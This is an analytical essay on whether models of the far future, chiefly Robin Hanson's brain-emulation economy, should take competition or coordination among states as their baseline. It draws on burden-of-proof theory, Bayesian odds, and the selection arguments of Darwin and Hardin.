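# Competition or Coordination as the Default Assumption in Models of the Far Future

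## What a baseline assumes and why this choice matters

A futurist model is an attempt to work out what a future society would be like if certain things were true. The modeller usually starts from a new technology, adds assumptions about how people and institutions will behave, and derives outcomes such as what people earn, who holds power, and how fast the economy grows. Economists and philosophers build such models for societies a century or more away. They have no data on those societies, so they have to assume a good deal.

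One of the assumptions concerns the main actors, meaning states, firms and whoever else makes large decisions by then. They may go on competing, each free to adopt whatever gives it an edge, or something such as a world government or a treaty may restrain them. A modeller who doesn't know which will happen still has to choose one as the baseline, the assumption the model starts from and keeps unless there is reason to change it. A household budget also has a baseline, such as the assumption that next year's salary will be similar to this year's, and a small error in it makes the budget slightly wrong. In models of the far future, the choice of baseline can determine whether nearly everyone in the model is rich or poor.

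### Ems and the price of labour

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, presents an unusually detailed model of this kind. Hanson supposes that engineers learn to make brain emulations, or "ems", by scanning a particular human brain finely enough to record which cells connect to which, then running a model of the same cells and connections on a fast computer. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the em reacts as the original person would. It can hold a conversation and do a job, and it remembers having been human. Hanson sets aside whether it is conscious. He also assumes that nobody understands ems well enough to make more than a few tweaks to them, though anyone with the file and the hardware can copy an em, speed it up, slow it down or erase it.

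The economy changes because ems can be copied. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a company that could fill a thousand programming jobs with copies of one excellent programmer. Suppose the hardware for one em rents for $1 an hour, and the first em accountant does work worth $50 an hour. Anyone who makes a second copy and hires it out at close to $50 clears nearly $49 an hour, so people keep making copies. Each extra accountant does slightly less valuable work, so the going wage falls. Copying remains profitable until the wage reaches about $1 an hour.

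Hanson's own estimate is a little looser. He expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers have scanned a thousand humans whose ems compete for jobs, and have found a thousand useful tweaks. In the invented example, that means about $4 an hour or less. If only one or two people had been scanned, their ems might hold out for better pay, but with a thousand competing, some will accept less.

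"Subsistence" has an odd sense here, because an em doesn't eat. Hanson expects ems to work most of the time but to escape hunger and sickness, and pleasant virtual surroundings cost very little to provide. Human workers would face the same market wage without those advantages, so they could no longer live on wages. They would have to live on what they own, such as land and shares, which would gain value quickly in an economy that doubles every month or so. In his talk *The Age of Em*, which shares its title with his book, Hanson adds that people who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged insurance or sharing beforehand. He guesses that some places would arrange it and others wouldn't.

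If everything else stays the same but a law that everybody obeys caps the number of em accountants at the point where the last one's work is still worth $20 an hour, the wage stays at $20, however cheap the hardware gets. Depending on the law, the $19 difference could go to the em, the holder of a copying permit or the tax office, so a cap doesn't guarantee that ems live well. But general subsistence wages no longer follow from the technology, and human accountants may keep some paid work too. An illegal copy would also earn its owner roughly $19 an hour, which is why it matters so much who can enforce the cap.

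Hanson accepts that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the mass creation of ems. His main scenario includes neither laws against copying nor stronger global governance, though he briefly discusses both as variations.

### Hanson's reasons for leaving regulation out

Most of the reasons Hanson gives are about method. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), a talk four years before the book, he said he would take the economist's usual approach and look at competitive scenarios with little regulation, where supply and demand determine outcomes. He said economists predict fairly reliably in such settings, and he called the low-regulation case "our best standard reference point" for discussing what any given intervention would do. He meant it as a starting point, and added that he wasn't arguing against regulation or denying that power might become concentrated.

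In the later talk, Hanson compared himself to someone looking for his keys under the lamppost, because he makes whatever simplifying assumptions yield concrete conclusions. Supply-and-demand analysis assumes many buyers and sellers, little regulation and a world where "no one's in charge", and he set out to describe what such a world would probably look like "if we did the least to avoid it". *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a 2015 George Mason University research proposal by Hanson, also connects his use of economics to the scenario he chose. It classes the book as an analysis of a "multipolar" future, in which many independent actors have influence, rather than a "unipolar" one, which a single actor or tight coalition dominates, and it describes economics as a discipline that mainly studies multipolar worlds.

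Reasons like these justify using an assumption as a starting point, not as a prediction, just as a physics teacher can leave out air resistance without predicting a vacuum. But ignoring air resistance works well for a cannonball and badly for a feather, and we can't learn from the method alone whether a similar simplification works for em wages.

Hanson also makes claims about the world. In the 2012 talk he called the fall in wages a very robust prediction that "only very draconian intervention globally could stop". In the book he argues that controlling copying would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. (An em is a file, so an inspector would presumably have to know what every sufficiently large computer was running.) In *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, an interview with Wright, he pointed out that organisms have competed for billions of years. He thinks competition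 will mostly remain strong, though it might become limited in some ways, and he treats competition as one of the most robust tools for predicting strange worlds.

The surveillance argument is the more relevant of these arguments to wages because it is specifically about copying. The long record of competition among organisms is weak evidence about whether governments could police data centres.

It isn't always clear which kind of reason Hanson is relying on. In the book's chapter summaries, he says he chose parameter values because they were either most likely or simple enough to support further analysis. As an example, he usually assumes that markets are "competitive with low regulation", but he doesn't say which reason applies. A passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduces at Econlib (2016) reads more like a forecast. In it, Hanson assumes that our social systems "will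 mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many find lamentable". In *Problem, No Solution Taboo?*, a blog post about the book's reception, Hanson writes that the book "mostly just accepts" the scenario in which robots take over and humans lose their wages. He alludes to his reasons for thinking that politics will fail to stop it, and insists that he is describing the outcome without recommending it.

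A reader who treats low regulation as a simplification can accept every step of the model without having a view about what ems will earn, but one who treats it as a forecast needs evidence that restraint will fail. Hanson doesn't claim great certainty. According to Slate Star Codex, he expected the book to be a useful guide to at least 10% of futures.

### Competition, coordination and the cases between

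In this report, a regime is the state of relations that a model assumes among its main actors. In a **competition regime**, no authority or agreement stops actors from adopting advantageous practices. In a **coordination regime**, a government, an agreement or a set of matching rules keeps nearly all actors from adopting some advantageous practice. Matching rules are similar laws that countries pass separately, without a treaty.

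The word "some" matters in that definition because states could jointly limit em copying and still compete over everything else. Asking whether a future is coordinated therefore makes little sense without specifying what the actors refrain from doing.

The most extreme form of coordination is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a **singleton**, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government with real control. A singleton can restrain everyone, but its rulers might choose not to. If they wanted cheap em labour, they might leave copying unrestricted, and em wages would fall much as they do in Hanson's model. Many independent states, meanwhile, can coordinate by keeping a treaty, so having many actors doesn't by itself make Hanson's multipolar future a competition regime. Wages are low in his model because there are many actors and nothing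 restrains them from copying ems.

Many possible futures fall between competition and coordination. For example, rival states might each license their em firms, inspect the firms' hardware and tax them to pay pensions to retired humans, yet let their em populations grow as fast as possible for fear of falling behind their neighbours. Markets within each country would be regulated, but nobody would govern the race between countries. In another case, a bloc with most of the world's computers might cap copying while a few outsiders don't. Whether that counts as coordination depends on how much the outsiders can do, which is an empirical question and often the hardest one to answer.

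Unrestrained competition worries people mainly because of where it might lead. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, defines an **evolutionary future** as one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced, and most people would probably have declined the change, but nobody could make that choice for humanity as a whole.

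Assadi defines an evolutionary future without judging whether it is bad. The definition also excludes a good deal of competition, because competition counts only if it emerged from uncoordinated actions that served no coherent purpose. If an actor such as a government deliberately sets up a market for a purpose, the rivalry inside that market doesn't make the future evolutionary.

He names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, and uses them to put a lower bound on its probability. Two are forms of coordination: a world government that bans advantageous practices, and strong multilateral coordination among states. The third is a defensive advantage so strong that local authorities could hold what they have and ignore competitive pressure. Such a state could keep its em population small and well paid whatever its neighbours did. So a competition regime leads to an evolutionary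 future only when those who decline an advantageous practice lose out to those who adopt it.

### Regulation within borders and restraint across them

Much of the dispute over baselines comes from confusing regulation with coordination. Regulation means rules within a jurisdiction, while coordination means restraint that holds across nearly all actors. Either can exist without the other, as the em case shows.

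| Who limits em copying | Regulation | Coordination on copying | What em wages do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | Fall close to the cost of hardware |
| One state, while its rivals allow copying | Strict, in one place | None | Fall among the rivals; stay up at home only if the state can keep cheap em labour out |
| Nobody, though every state has safety rules and taxes for ems | Everywhere | None | Fall close to the cost of running an em lawfully |
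| Nearly every state, by treaty or matching laws | Everywhere | Yes | Stay above cost, by an amount that depends on the cap |

People often miss the third row. Hanson describes his baseline as low regulation, but his wage result requires much less than that. He writes that many legal regimes could govern the creation of ems, and that what mainly matters for the rest of the book is that ems are usually created to fill jobs worth a few times their hardware cost. The wage result would hold even if every em city had extensive safety laws, as long as none of them limited the number of copies. Some of his other conclusions are more fragile, since ordinary local rules could prevent both the very fast growth he expects and the allocation of city land by auction instead of central zoning.

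Caplan's criticism at Econlib addresses those conclusions. He doubts that an em economy could double every month, since something as simple as zoning might slow it down. He expects Hanson to reply that the em economy will start in whichever country has the friendliest rules, and he answers that even the friendliest countries have plenty of regulatory hurdles. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't apply to wages unless the hurdles in nearly every country that matters include a limit on copying. Hanson's remark about draconian global intervention concerns what it would take to stop the fall in wages, so it doesn't answer the objection that planning departments will slow the building of em cities.

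Competition and coordination affect each other. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times its original size after a year, and a country that had held back would have very little time to persuade the leader to join a treaty. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. At that pace, a year's head start would make an economy only a few percent larger, and negotiators could take decades. National rules can also accumulate until they look like coordination, even with no world government to impose them. Assadi observes that many countries restrict civilian nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries somewhat less competitive.

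Some regulation in the far future is very likely, then, and a modeller can accept this while still assuming a competition regime. It is harder to know whether nearly all actors will refrain from the one practice that drives the result. Nobody has seen a society of ems try, and the precedents of farming and nuclear power point in different directions. The modeller therefore has to choose which regime to assume on thin evidence.

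## Deciding what the baseline is for and who bears the burden of proof

People who disagree about whether competition is the right baseline often want the baseline for different purposes. Someone deciding how much to save before ems arrive wants the most probable case. An economist opening up a new topic wants the case that is easiest to analyse. Someone who wants to know what a treaty on copying would achieve needs to compare it with the case in which nobody intervenes. The best baseline for one purpose may be wrong for another, so a modeller has to choose the purpose before it makes sense to ask who bears the burden of proof.

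### Three purposes of a baseline

Knowing which case is most probable is less informative than it seems. Suppose a modeller gives a competition regime 45%, a coordination regime 30% and the cases between them 25%. Competition is the most probable of the three, but she still thinks there is a 55% chance that it is the wrong assumption. The ranking also depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she splits competition into a peaceful version at 25% and a warlike one at 20%, coordination becomes the most probable case, though her beliefs haven't changed.

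Hanson's lamppost comparison rests on a different consideration, ease of analysis. In the interview with Wright, he argues that competition makes prediction easier because we can predict what poor creatures will do by knowing only what they need to do to survive, whereas for rich creatures we have to know what they want. He therefore thinks he can say more about ems than about humans fifty years from now, who will probably still be rich and may want different things. In the George Mason University proposal, he makes the suitably limited claim that another multipolar scenario covers "a non-trivial fraction of interesting cases".

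Competition may be easier to model than coordination, but that doesn't make it more likely. If a law kept em accountants' wages at $20 an hour, the modeller would have to work out what an em with money to spare would buy and what the lawmakers wanted. Her forecast would be harder, but the law would be no less likely.

A coordinated society can also be analysed. When the conversation with Wright turns to UFO reports, Hanson sketches an alien civilisation that has banned its own members from founding colonies. He remarks that because the ability to prevent competition is unusual, it lets us infer more about the aliens. For example, they would have to enforce the ban on any neighbours who might expand, which would explain why they had come here and gone nowhere else. A modeller could ask similar questions about a world that caps em copying, such as who inspects the computers.

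A baseline in which nobody acts is useful for measuring the effects of interventions, much as a budget office projects spending under current law before estimating the cost of a new bill. But it is hard to decide whose actions to leave out. If ems took most human jobs, voters and legislators would presumably react, so a model that assumes they don't can be used to measure interventions but not to forecast what will happen.

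Hanson does argue for treating it as a forecast. He told Wright that nobody chose or voted on the large-scale outcomes of history, and that he expects this to continue. In his example, the first person to make ems will have reasons for making a few, and so will the hundredth, but nobody will ever choose to have a billion. He says he would be wrong if, before ems arrive, humanity became able to foresee such a change, vote on it together and carry out the decision. Whether that will happen is an empirical question, so the modeller can look for evidence on it.

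A modeller could therefore believe that coordination on em copying is 70% likely and still be right to start with a competitive model. It would give her a specific wage, about $1 an hour, and she could see what determines it and compare it with the $20 under a cap. She would be wrong only if she then predicted that ems will earn subsistence wages, because she gives the assumption behind that result at most a 30% chance of being true.

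### Who must argue, and with what evidence

The phrase "burden of proof" causes similar confusion because it can refer to who has to argue, to the probability a modeller starts from, or to what she should assume when the evidence is inconclusive.

Much of the later writing on the burden of proof goes back to Richard Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). Whately, an English churchman and logician, held that nobody need defend an existing institution until someone argues against it. The critic then has to show that a change could improve matters, not just that the institution is inconvenient. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) quotes his definition of a presumption, which implies only that a supposition "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". Whately's presumption in favour of an institution therefore didn't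 mean that the institution was probably good. In the same sense, competition could be the default in a debate even if all the participants thought it unlikely.

Aijaz and colleagues distinguish a duty to provide evidence during a discussion from a duty to possess evidence for what one believes. The duty to provide evidence often falls on one side because people have limited time. For example, someone who says that dinosaurs are extinct shouldn't have to prove it every time the subject comes up. But when people only want to know the truth, the duty to possess evidence is the same for both sides. Anything that makes competition ten percentage points more probable makes its alternatives, combined, ten points less probable. So a modeller who is 90% sure of competition needs evidence as strong as one who is 90% sure of coordination.

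The burden of proof also depends on how strong a claim each side makes. Aijaz and colleagues discuss a rule from the philosopher William Lycan that anyone who calls something impossible must argue for it, unless the impossibility is obvious. Under that rule, someone who says states could never limit em copying has to argue for that claim, while someone who says they could does not. But someone who says states will limit it is making a much stronger claim and needs to support it.

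Having the presumption can even be a handicap. Whately observed that people who grow up with an established belief often never ask the reasons for it. They first think about it when somebody objects, and then try to answer every objection without having looked at the case in favour. Economists who have always worked with competitive markets might be in this position. They could be very good at rebutting proposals for global regulation and still lack a positive argument that em copying will go unregulated.

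### Starting odds and what evidence does to them

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that Whately's idea doesn't belong in ordinary argument. They charged that Whately and his successors had hastily transferred the idea from the courts, as Walton and Macagno report in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010). A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt". People discussing a question often just want to become more or less confident of the answer, which doesn't require a threshold. On this Bayesian account, each person starts with a prior probability and revises it as evidence comes in.

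Walton and Macagno think the legal model is still useful. In a trial, what a party must establish by the end differs from what it must answer at a given moment, and they find the same difference in everyday arguments. That seems right about debates. But a forecaster can report a probability of 65% and stop there, so Hahn and Oaksford's account suits forecasting better.

A modeller who thinks competition is 80% likely and coordination 20% likely has odds of 4 to 1 for competition. When new evidence arrives, she estimates how probable it was under each regime and adjusts her odds by the ratio. Suppose that, decades before ems, the major powers sign a treaty on inspecting data centres and keep it for ten years. She thinks there was a 40% chance of this if the world was heading for coordination and a 10% chance if it was heading for competition. The evidence is four times as likely under coordination,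 so her odds become even. If it were only twice as likely, her odds would fall to 2 to 1, leaving competition at 67%. To reach 4 to 1 for coordination, she would need evidence 16 times as likely under coordination. Two such treaties would be enough only if they were independent within each regime, but states that have kept one inspection treaty are more likely to keep another whichever regime follows.

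Heavy domestic regulation hardly changes the odds. A modeller might expect to see it with 99% probability if the world is heading for coordination, but also with 95% probability if it is heading for competition, because states can regulate strictly while racing each other. The probability of competition then drops from 80% to about 79%. Someone who cites thousands of pages of national rules as evidence for global restraint has to explain why those rules would be less likely without it.

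Starting odds of 4 to 1 are also a fairly light burden. In his discussion of UFOs with Wright, Hanson puts the prior probability that a given person murdered another given person at about one in a million, yet courts hear such cases and evidence can overcome the prior. Reaching even odds of guilt takes evidence about a million times as likely under guilt as under innocence, while the modeller needs evidence only four times as likely under coordination as under competition. Economists who demand overwhelming proof of coordination are either starting from much longer odds than 4 to 1 or applying a standard from criminal trials.

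### What to assume when the evidence runs out

Sometimes people have to decide even though they can't find more evidence. Walton and Macagno illustrate this with an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. One person wants a friend to invest in his property, and a second person opposes the investment. If the friend stays in doubt, he won't invest, and the opponent wins without saying anything. The first person therefore bears what Wigmore called the risk of non-persuasion.

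A modeller with time to run only one version of her model is in the friend's position and needs a rule for choosing. But a rule for choosing under ignorance doesn't tell her what is probable. Walton and Macagno quote Richard Gaskins's description of a common abuse: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". In the dispute over baselines, an example would be arguing that competition is likely because nobody has shown how a treaty on ems could hold.

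Failing to find something can be good evidence that it doesn't exist if someone has looked for it thoroughly. People have dug up enough of the Earth that they would probably know by now if dinosaurs were still around, but no one has been able to examine em societies in the same way. Whately adds that a refuted argument should count for nothing, since its conclusion may still be true. Refuting a particular plan for a global cap therefore removes one reason to expect coordination, and the modeller should return to the odds she had before she heard the plan.

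### Keeping the status quo

Whately's presumption in favour of existing institutions is the most familiar rule for choosing a default. A modeller who follows it would assume that states will keep competing, because they have no common government, and that each will keep regulating heavily within its borders. Governments already license doctors, inspect factories and decide where people may build. The modeller still couldn't infer from these assumptions whether nearly all states will limit em copying.

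It is also unclear whether the modeller should hold fixed today's institutions or today's results, such as wages. Hanson explained to Wright that people are rich now because wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries. Before that, population kept up with wealth and people stayed poor. Ems would let population grow faster than wealth. Wages would then fall unless institutions changed, so a modeller who adds such a technology can't hold both fixed.

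Whately saw that presumptions could conflict. He wrote that there is a presumption against every change and another against every restriction, since he thought a restriction was bad in itself unless it prevented something worse. A cap on em copying would be both a change and a restriction, so today both presumptions count against it. If the cap had already been in force for twenty years, the presumption against change would favor keeping it, so the verdict depends on when the model starts.

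He also allowed that the presumption could differ between people. A member of the Church of England and a Presbyterian were each entitled to stay in their own church until they had a reason to leave. Similarly, a scholar of international relations may see a world without a government as normal, while a scholar of administrative law sees agencies and permits everywhere, and each will think the other bears the burden of proof.

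For em wages, the relevant level is international, where the status quo is competition. This only weakly supports the competition regime, because Whately meant his rule for deciding whether to abolish institutions people already live under, and no one lives under any rules about ems. Whether existing arrangements last longer than forecasters expect is a separate, empirical question.

### Simpler models and fewer conditions

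Preferring the simpler model usually favours competition too. To model competition, the modeller needs a supply curve, a demand curve and the price of hardware. To model coordination, she also has to specify who sets the cap and at what level, how inspectors find illegal copies, and who gets the $19 an hour.

But some coordinated worlds are very simple. If a singleton wants as much output as possible and can enforce its orders, that one goal explains most of what happens, and we don't need to model many rival em clans. Finding out what the singleton wants is the complicated part, but we can't fill that gap in our knowledge by assuming there is no singleton. Simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between two models that fit the same data equally well, but we have no data on em societies.

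The rule of preferring the assumption with fewer conditions sounds similar but rests on a theorem. A claim can't be more probable than one it implies, so "states cap em copying and share the proceeds" is never more probable than "states cap em copying". An advocate of competition might extend this by arguing that coordination requires agreement, inspection, punishment and persistence, whereas competition requires only that nothing happens.

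The extension doesn't work, because neither regime contains the other. Competition also has conditions, since it requires every route to restraint to fail. Suppose that a world government has a 10% chance of limiting copying, a treaty 25% and matching national laws 20%, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 54%. Competition is then only slightly more likely than not, even though each route to coordination is unlikely. Lower chances for each route would make competition much more likely. Either way, the modeller needs to estimate how likely the conditions are, because she can't tell which regime is more probable by counting them.

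### Avoiding the costlier error

The last rule is to assume whatever would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong. Aijaz and colleagues give the example of a man who wants to clean his brother's gutters, but the only ladder long enough may be unsafe. He should stay on the ground unless he has good evidence that the ladder is safe, because a fall would be far worse than dirty gutters. If he were instead late for an appointment and had to choose between two roads, either mistake would be equally bad, so he should take whichever road the evidence favors.

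For someone who lives on wages, this rule favours planning for competition. She may starve if wages collapse and she hasn't saved, whereas saving for a collapse that never comes only means going without some holidays. If insurance costs $5,000 and would prevent a loss of $100,000, it pays for itself on average whenever the chance of a collapse is above 5%, so she should buy it even if she thinks coordination is 90% likely.

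The consequences of a wrong assumption are different for a diplomat. If she assumes coordination is possible and it isn't, she has wasted some years on talks. If she assumes competition is inevitable and never opens the talks, the world may miss an achievable treaty. Under the same rule, she should therefore act as if coordination could work. The saver and the diplomat may agree on every probability and still need different defaults, so the rule can't establish one regime as the default for everybody.

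It also doesn't settle what they should believe. The man with the ladder may reasonably think it is probably safe and still not climb it. McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *Determining Error Bounds for Hypothesis Tests in Risk Assessment*, raise a related problem about environmental decisions. Likelihoods and costs are hard to measure, so analysts tend to use default limits for how often a test may give a false alarm or miss a real effect. They argue that those limits may suit science, but that using them uniformly in risk regulation isn't necessarily rational. Always assuming the worst regime has the same weakness, because which regime is worst to be wrong about depends on the decision.

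### Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had to choose a default for the whole world in *The Year 2000* (1967), and did so openly. Kahn was a prominent military strategist and futurist, and Muehlhauser (2017) calls the book one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. They wrote it at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, for a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The commission evidently thought the choice deserved attention, since *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the Academy's journal Daedalus, includes separate commission discussions of "baselines for the future" and alternative futures, along with an article by Kahn and Wiener.

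Kahn and Wiener began with a group of long-running trends that they called the multifold trend. They extended these trends and newly emerging tendencies into a "surprise-free" projection, and described a "standard world" to go with it. Then they added "canonical variations", in which the world was more integrated, more inward-looking or in greater disarray.

They defended their choice of projection only on the ground that it seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. They could still think it improbable, since any one detailed account of the next 33 years is improbable, and they said that a future without surprises would be very surprising. The projection was therefore partly a best guess and partly a fixed point from which to describe variations. The Hudson Institute continued the practice in *Hudson Standard World #1*, which presents a "basic surprise-free, largely business-as-usual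 projection" as the first of ten alternatives for 1975–2000.

Their default for regimes fell between competition and coordination. According to *Toward the Year 2000*, a Kirkus review of the book, they expected no world government by 2000 but increasingly rational conduct among nations. They were right about world government, but East Germany, which they expected to survive and become more legitimate, had been gone for ten years by then. Both forecasts kept an existing arrangement in place, and assuming "no surprises" worked for only one of them.

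The method also did not specify which part of the past to extend. A separate Hudson Institute text gives the example of a country whose economy grew by 2% a year for a long time and then by 6% for the past ten years. An analyst could extend either rate or something in between, depending on what she thinks caused the change, and according to the text she can usually rationalise whichever she picks. Anyone projecting relations between states has the same problem, with less to measure. In all of recorded history no government has ruled all states, but a modeller who looks only at the decades since 1945 will also find states signing treaties on trade, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer.

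## Testing the argument that one defector restores competition

States have signed enough treaties since 1945 to make restraint among them look possible. An advocate of the competition baseline can answer that the usual behaviour of states hardly matters, because if 199 governments limit em copying and one doesn't, that one will grow until the limits elsewhere make no difference. A modeller who accepts this argument needs to know only whether any government will refuse to limit copying.

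A **defector** is an actor that adopts a practice the others have given up or banned. The **weakest-link argument** is the claim that restraint fails as soon as one actor defects, so competition is the safer assumption. It needs four premises:

1. The practice gives an actor that adopts it an advantage over those that refrain.
2. The advantage compounds, so the adopter's share of the world's people, output or power keeps rising.
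3. At least one actor able to adopt the practice will do so.
4. The others can neither stop that actor nor shut it out.

Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put only 41% on all four.

The argument assumes that the defector's advantage compounds, which is easy to overlook. If a country with 0.1% of world output permits something that makes it 20% richer just once, its share rises to about 0.12% and stays there, and other countries can continue to forgo the practice. A country that relaxed its rules on nuclear power might gain in this way, with cheaper electricity but no lasting increase in growth.

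### From population control to ems

Charles Galton Darwin, a physicist and a grandson of the naturalist, made an early version of the argument in *The Next Million Years* (1952). As Time's *Million-Year Prophecy* explains, he relied on "social physics". Physicists can predict the pressure that billions of gas molecules exert without predicting the path of any one molecule, and Darwin thought large numbers of people were predictable in the same way. He expected them to multiply up to the limit of their food supply. He thought birth control wouldn't prevent this, because peoples who limited their births would be replaced by those who didn't. Only a strong world government could enforce a limit, according to Time, and Darwin doubted that one would last more than a few centuries. Once it weakened, some nation or creed would start to outbreed the rest.

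In *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, Darwin (1953) explained the mechanism to a critic by imagining a cheap contraceptive pill that anyone in the world could get. People who used it would tend to have smaller families than people who refused it. Any religion that forbade the pill would therefore gain, since its followers would have the most children and most children adopt their parents' creed. Darwin granted that children from small families would be better brought up. But he thought general prosperity would keep the children of large families alive too, and that in hard times greater numbers would win.

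*A Depressing World* (1952), The Spectator's review of the book, picks out another step in Darwin's argument, that if the birth rate fell in Western Europe, population pressure from elsewhere would fill the gap. The reviewer suspected several fallacies in the book but declined to list them. One may be the assumption that Western Europe couldn't keep the newcomers out, which is the premise about containment.

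*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) makes two arguments that people often treat as one, the first of which is about incentives. A herdsman who adds an animal to a pasture open to all keeps everything he earns from it, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The extra grazing harms the group by −1, but he bears only a fraction of that harm. With ten herdsmen, he gains nearly 1 and loses 0.1, so he adds the animal. The others reason the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

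The other argument, which Hardin credits to Darwin, is about selection. If a government appeals to people's consciences to have fewer children, some will respond more than others. Those who respond least will have more children, and their descendants will make up a growing share of each generation. In the pasture everyone has a reason to defect, whereas here most people may sincerely refrain and still be gradually replaced by the minority who don't.

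Hardin concluded that only voluntary restraint is hopeless, and he wanted "coercive laws or taxing devices" to deal with pollution. He argues that people "become free to pursue other goals" once they see the need for mutual coercion. His paper therefore supports competition as a baseline only where nobody can enforce restraint. A national legislature can, but states have no legislature above them, which is why Darwin thought so much depended on a world government.

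A commons can survive even without a government. Assadi recounts the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's example of Alanya, a fishing community in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. If a fisher took the wrong spot, the person whose turn it was would presumably notice. States that suspect one another of running secret data centres would find it harder to spot cheating.

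Population hasn't behaved as Darwin and Hardin expected, at least so far. Hardin wrote that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time. The populations of Japan and Italy have since stopped growing, and no law in either country limits births. Birth rates have fallen in most countries, including many where the largest church opposes contraception. The weak point in the argument is probably the assumption that children keep their parents' creed. If couples in a strict creed have four children each, its membership doubles every generation, but if half of those children leave, it doesn't grow.

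This wouldn't have troubled Darwin, who considered a single century unimportant. He thought well-fed populations double about every hundred years. At that rate, a creed that began with 0.1% of an otherwise constant population would need about a thousand years to match everyone else in number, which is a short time in a forecast covering a million years but a very long one in a model of the year 2200.

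Hanson's version replaces childbirth with copying. According to Slate Star Codex, he expects that copying the 1% of people who accept a given arrangement would make it possible to ignore the moral objections of the other 99% in an em world. This removes the problem with inheritance, because a copy starts with the opinions of its original. For example, a thousand copies of an accountant who is willing to work for $4 an hour would initially be willing to work for that wage too.

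Copying a willing accountant also requires someone who owns the hardware and a government that permits the copying or fails to notice it. With billions of people to scan, we can assume that some will be willing. It's harder to predict whether any government will allow the copying, and most of the uncertainty about em wages concerns that question.

### How competition selects practices

Selection can change a population even if nobody in it changes their mind. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that this happens to whole societies, because economic and military competition restrict which technologies and institutions can last. A society that goes without an advantageous practice may lose a war or its trade, or it may copy its rivals to avoid either loss, and the practice spreads in every case. A historian can see people making choices over a decade, but over a thousand years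 she may mostly see which choices survived.

The advantage doesn't have to decide every contest. Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* claims only that a higher level of technology increases the chance that a culture or state will survive. Suppose technologically advanced societies have a 90% chance of surviving each century and the others have an 80% chance. After ten centuries, about 35% of the advanced societies remain, compared with 11% of the others, although an observer in any one century would have noticed little difference.

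Selection of this kind takes time, and the same practice has to remain advantageous throughout. Assadi, citing Dafoe, argues that technology has recently changed too fast for any practice to stay advantageous long enough to take over everywhere. For example, institutions that suited an economy of railways may not suit one of computers. Assadi thinks this may be why so many apparently uncompetitive practices survive today. If technological change slowed down or stopped, selection would have time to work again.

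So the age of the society in the model matters. A small advantage probably won't reshape the next century, because other advantages will become more important. But it could decide the outcome in a technologically stagnant society ten thousand years from now.

### Whether anyone will defect

Suppose each of n actors able to adopt a practice does so with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them refrain is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, this probability is 13% for 200 actors, roughly the number of states in the world, and 95% for five. Two people who agree on how tempting em copying is could therefore disagree about whether anyone will defect, because they have different numbers of actors in mind.

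The 1% also has to be the chance of defection over the whole period in the model. If five actors each have a 1% chance of defecting in every decade, the probability that none of them defects in a thousand years is below 1%.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to expect that p won't be negligible. It describes the present world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments have a limited ability to prevent their citizens from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution reliably solves coordination problems between governments. Motives also vary widely. Many actors mainly pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would cause enormous destruction even if doing so badly harmed them.

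In a population of billions, nearly any given action will appeal to someone. How much this matters depends on what a single person can do. Bostrom is largely concerned with technologies that would let a small group devastate a civilisation, and in that case one person with an unusual motive may be enough. But someone who wants to undercut em wages needs data centres, electricity, customers and a government that lets them operate, and governments are fewer and less varied than people.

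Even among a few governments, the least willing one matters most. If four have a 1% chance of defecting and the fifth has a 30% chance, restraint holds with probability 0.99⁴ × 0.7, or 67%. A modeller can therefore improve this estimate more by studying the government most likely to defect than by studying the typical one.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that states defect independently. States face the same technology, read the same research and watch one another, so they will tend to be tempted at the same time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that em copying never becomes tempting enough for anyone to break the limit, and a 10% chance that some breakthrough makes it much more profitable, in which case each state defects with probability 10%. Each state's overall chance of defecting is still 1%. But with 200 states, the probability that nobody defects is now about 90%, up from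 13% under independence. With five states, it rises only from 95% to 96%.

This also has a downside for coordination. Among 200 states, we should expect about two defectors in the independent case but about 20 after the breakthrough. Twenty defectors are much harder to contain than two, partly because they could trade with each other.

Imitation has a similar effect. Once one state defects, its neighbours may follow because they are afraid of falling behind. This doesn't alter the chance that everyone refrains, since somebody has to go first before anyone can imitate, but it does alter how many defectors the remaining states face. (Whether they could ever restore the limit is a further question.)

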